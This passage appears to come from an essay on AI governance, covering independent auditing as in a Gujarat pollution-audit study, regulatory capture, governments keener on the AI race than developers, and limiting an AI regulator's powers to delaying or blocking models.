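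Audits can become much more accurate when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, though only a few firms may be able to audit a frontier model, which would make random assignment less useful.

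Capture can also begin inside the government. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines, and that Emil Michael is one of its vice chairs. Michael is also in charge of speeding up the Pentagon's use of AI, so he must now both promote AI and help oversee its safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for nuclear power.

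### Civilians who want the race more

Outside authority doesn't correct an organization's belief in a race when the people who hold that authority believe in the race even more strongly. In 1949 most members of the Atomic Energy Commission, and all the advisers who signed its advisory committee's report, opposed an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, but the president and leading members of Congress wanted one. Three presidents in a row supported the American supersonic airliner.

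Amodei, Altman and Hassabis supported a slower pace in September 2026, and US President Trump rejected it. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and has promised not to "stifle" the technology. His government tried to punish Anthropic for keeping two limits on what the military could do with its models. If Congress gave such a government more power over AI developers, officials could use that power to make developers less careful.

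Outside authority rarely belongs to one person. Congress overruled President Nixon on the supersonic airliner, and American states and the EU can act on AI when the White House will not. The EU has no American lead to protect, but it has AI companies that would gain if their American competitors had to slow down, so its judgments need checking too.

Officials who want to race could take over an AI regulator. Congress could limit the damage by giving the agency the power to delay or block a model, but not to order a company to release one or remove its safeguards. If those officials refused to block anything, developers would be about as free as they are now. The officials could still threaten to block a model to win some other concession, as the Pentagon used its power over suppliers against Anthropic. A company would have some protection if the agency had to publish its evidence and defend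 each decision in court.
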